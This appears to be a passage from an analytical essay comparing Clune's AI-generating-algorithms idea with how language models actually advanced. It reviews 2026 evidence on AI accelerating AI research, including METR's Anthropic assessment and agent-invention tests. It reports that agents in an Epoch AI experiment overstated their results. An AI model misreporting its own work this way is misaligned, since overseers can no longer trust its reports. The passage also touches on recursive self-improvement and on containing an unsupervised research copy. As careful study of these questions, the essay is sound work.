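AlphaStar shows that a narrow task can be learned with far less computation than evolution used. It played StarCraft II at the level of top human players, although by Cotra's estimate its entire training used less computation than evolution performed in one second. A naive comparison of computation would put it on the level of the earliest jellyfish-like animals. But AlphaStar had help from people, who chose the game, designed the network and supplied recordings of human matches to learn from. An AI-GA could count on the same reduction in computation only if it found its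 own substitutes for that help.

Cotra did not think that training would have to use as much computation as evolution did. The report gives a roughly 90 percent chance that 10^41 operations or fewer would be enough to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, so 10^41 is more useful as a rough ceiling than as a prediction.

### The shortcut through human text

The AI models that advanced fastest after 2019 were large networks trained on text that people had already written, and then trained further. Their developers did not closely follow either of Clune's paths, because they neither assembled dozens of separately invented parts nor waited for intelligence to emerge in simulated worlds.

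Human text let these models skip much of the work that an AI-GA would have had to do. It records the results of science, argument and everyday problem-solving, so a network can learn from discoveries without repeating the work behind them. Training the models took a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used, an amount much closer to that of one human lifetime. Cotra had considered a hypothesis in which training a transformative model would take about a thousand times the computation of a human brain up to age 32, or 10^27 operations, and gave it only about a 5 percent chance. The largest runs have now reached that level. Whether or not the resulting models are transformative in Cotra's sense, they can do a wide range of useful work.

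Clune had partly foreseen the value of human data. In the 2019 essay, he suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet so that it could make tasks from textbooks, photographs and videos. But this was an aid to the third pillar, and Clune described AI-GAs as "a bet on learning in simulated worlds". He also listed generating text, along with playing Go, among the tasks that would not suddenly make a computer sentient, however much computation went into them. That claim is about sentience rather than ability, but it suggests that Clune did not expect the breakthrough to come from text.

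Language models also developed something like the second pillar without a separate meta-learning project. They can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed, as Clune's networks with memory do.

Clune writes that if the manual path turned out to need only a few simple principles, with everything else learned, it would look more like an AI-GA. By that definition, the language models of the early 2020s could count as a success for AI-GAs, but a prediction that covers any simple, successful learning system is hard to prove wrong. The more distinctive prediction was that algorithms would invent the architecture, the learning rule and the environments, and people still did most of that work for these models.

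### Whether open-endedness is essential

By 2024, some researchers had combined the two ideas. Hughes and colleagues argue that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, are general but not open-ended. Their main example of an open-ended system that isn't general is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. As it trained by playing itself, it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that people could learn from, but it could never discover anything outside Go.

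An open-ended search could take a foundation model beyond its training data, and the model's knowledge could guide the search. OMNI-EPIC and FunSearch already combined the two in part. This combination avoids much of the computation required by Clune's original plan, since the search no longer has to start from nothing.

Hughes and colleagues go further and call open-endedness essential for artificial superhuman intelligence, which they define as AI that performs a wide range of tasks better than any human. They argue that people keep inventing new things, so a system that outperforms people at everything must be able to invent them too. They add that companies may soon run out of high-quality text, and that larger fixed datasets are unlikely to produce endless discovery anyway.

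One objection is that what a superhuman AI must be able to do doesn't determine how researchers should build it. Chemists must be able to discover new compounds, but a university can train them with a fixed syllabus. Similarly, a company might train a model by ordinary methods and find afterwards that it can make discoveries. The argument gives researchers a reason to try open-ended search, but doesn't show that it is necessary.

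Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer, which causes another difficulty. If an AI's proofs were always correct but eventually became too complicated for anyone to follow, the AI would be superhuman at mathematics but no longer open-ended for people. They could choose a more capable observer, but then open-endedness would no longer guarantee that people could understand the results.

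"Superhuman" also has a weaker meaning that does not require endless invention. An AI that outperformed every expert on all of today's problems would change the world even if it then stopped improving. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only for a limited time, but this is a much weaker requirement than their title suggests.

The prediction about data is stronger. Once developers have used most of the good text, further progress must come from another source, such as practice on tasks with checkable answers. A system that generates its own useful practice tasks would do part of what Clune wanted from the third pillar, even if it could not do so forever.

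### AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence of AI contributing to its own development comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing and staffing data, and surveys of Anthropic's employees, and interviewed about 15 of them.

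METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. If this means 80 percent of the extra speed, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

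The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the reasoning. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

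Even so, METR had access to more information than the public, and it disclosed the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Other evidence points to rapid progress in the engineering side of research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of largely software-based tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models can handle tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, with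 only loose instructions.

Faster engineering speeds up research by a smaller amount. For example, if a research team spends half its time writing code and half on other necessary work, AI that made coding instantaneous but changed nothing else would at most double the team's output. This argument appears in a discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher. The argument's importance depends on how easily more experiments can substitute for better ideas, and Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the essay's assumptions.

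Mowshowitz (2026) is more alarmed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). He emphasizes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. This is possible, but a bottleneck in producing new ideas might not be visible while there are still plenty of known ideas to develop.

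### Agents still struggle to invent

Tests that leave the whole research project to AI have gone much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique that worked as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. Humans had recently invented that technique, which has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced it.

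The best attempt by an agent achieved only 15 percent of the human method's improvement, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents also overstated their results. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

Epoch AI set a demanding standard by comparing the agents with a method successful enough to publish, since most human research ideas fail and never become papers. The test covered only one invention. It shows that the agents could not reliably reproduce a good research result, but not how they compare with an ordinary researcher. To measure that, Epoch AI would have to give people the same problem, budget and starting information.

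In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more of the research process by giving agents two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A different model and harness failed in similar ways, so the problem was not limited to one system. The sample was small, and researchers who have just finished their own study may judge another one strictly, though they also know best what a good answer requires.

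The company Prime Intellect found a similar limit on a research task with a measurable score. It cut off internet access because agents in earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly from relying too much on existing work. Models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. The successful ingredients all resembled published ones.

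These failures are compatible with METR's findings because METR measured the progress of a company where people and AI work together, while the other tests measured what agents could do alone. An assistant that runs experiments quickly can double a good researcher's output even if it can't choose a worthwhile question.

Companies such as Recursive and Sakana AI are now trying to close this gap. In 2019 Clune wrote that very few scientists worked on AI-GAs, but the investment Clune asked for has begun to arrive. This investment shows that informed people consider the approach promising, but it is not evidence that the approach works.

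### AI-GA or AI-assisted engineering

The systems of 2026 are still closer to AI-assisted engineering than to an AI-GA. Hyperagents, for example, rewrote the software around a fixed language model but did not change the model's architecture or learning algorithm, or generate the environment it learned in. Research at the largest companies covers more of the process but still involves people. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened.

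Anthropic also said that people made less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of research. This doesn't necessarily mean that the research was almost fully automated, because decisions differ greatly in importance. If an AI makes 95 choices about the details of experiments and a person makes 5 about which projects to pursue, the person may still determine most of the result. A count would be more informative if it separated routine choices from those that changed the course of a project.

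*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes tracking the automation of AI research task by task. The title refers to O\*NET, a US database that describes occupations by their tasks. Such a record could show whether AI had taken over choosing questions and judging results, or only coding and running experiments. It would also make companies easier to compare than a single figure for overall acceleration would.

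A company could test the difference more directly by dividing its computing budget between two copies of the same research program. The first would have its usual staff. In the second, people could stop the work for safety reasons but could not otherwise guide it. If the second copy soon stopped producing useful ideas, the company would still be doing AI-assisted engineering. If it kept pace with the first for months while inventing its own training tasks and methods, the program would be much closer to what Clune described.

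The company would also need to know whether improvements in its AI were speeding up further improvement. It could keep an older AI as the researcher in a third copy and let the others use each new model as it appeared. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports a small version of this comparison, in which the original agent made every modification and progress slowed. At the scale of a frontier laboratory the experiment would be expensive, and the unstaffed copy would need strong containment because it would test what happens without human direction.
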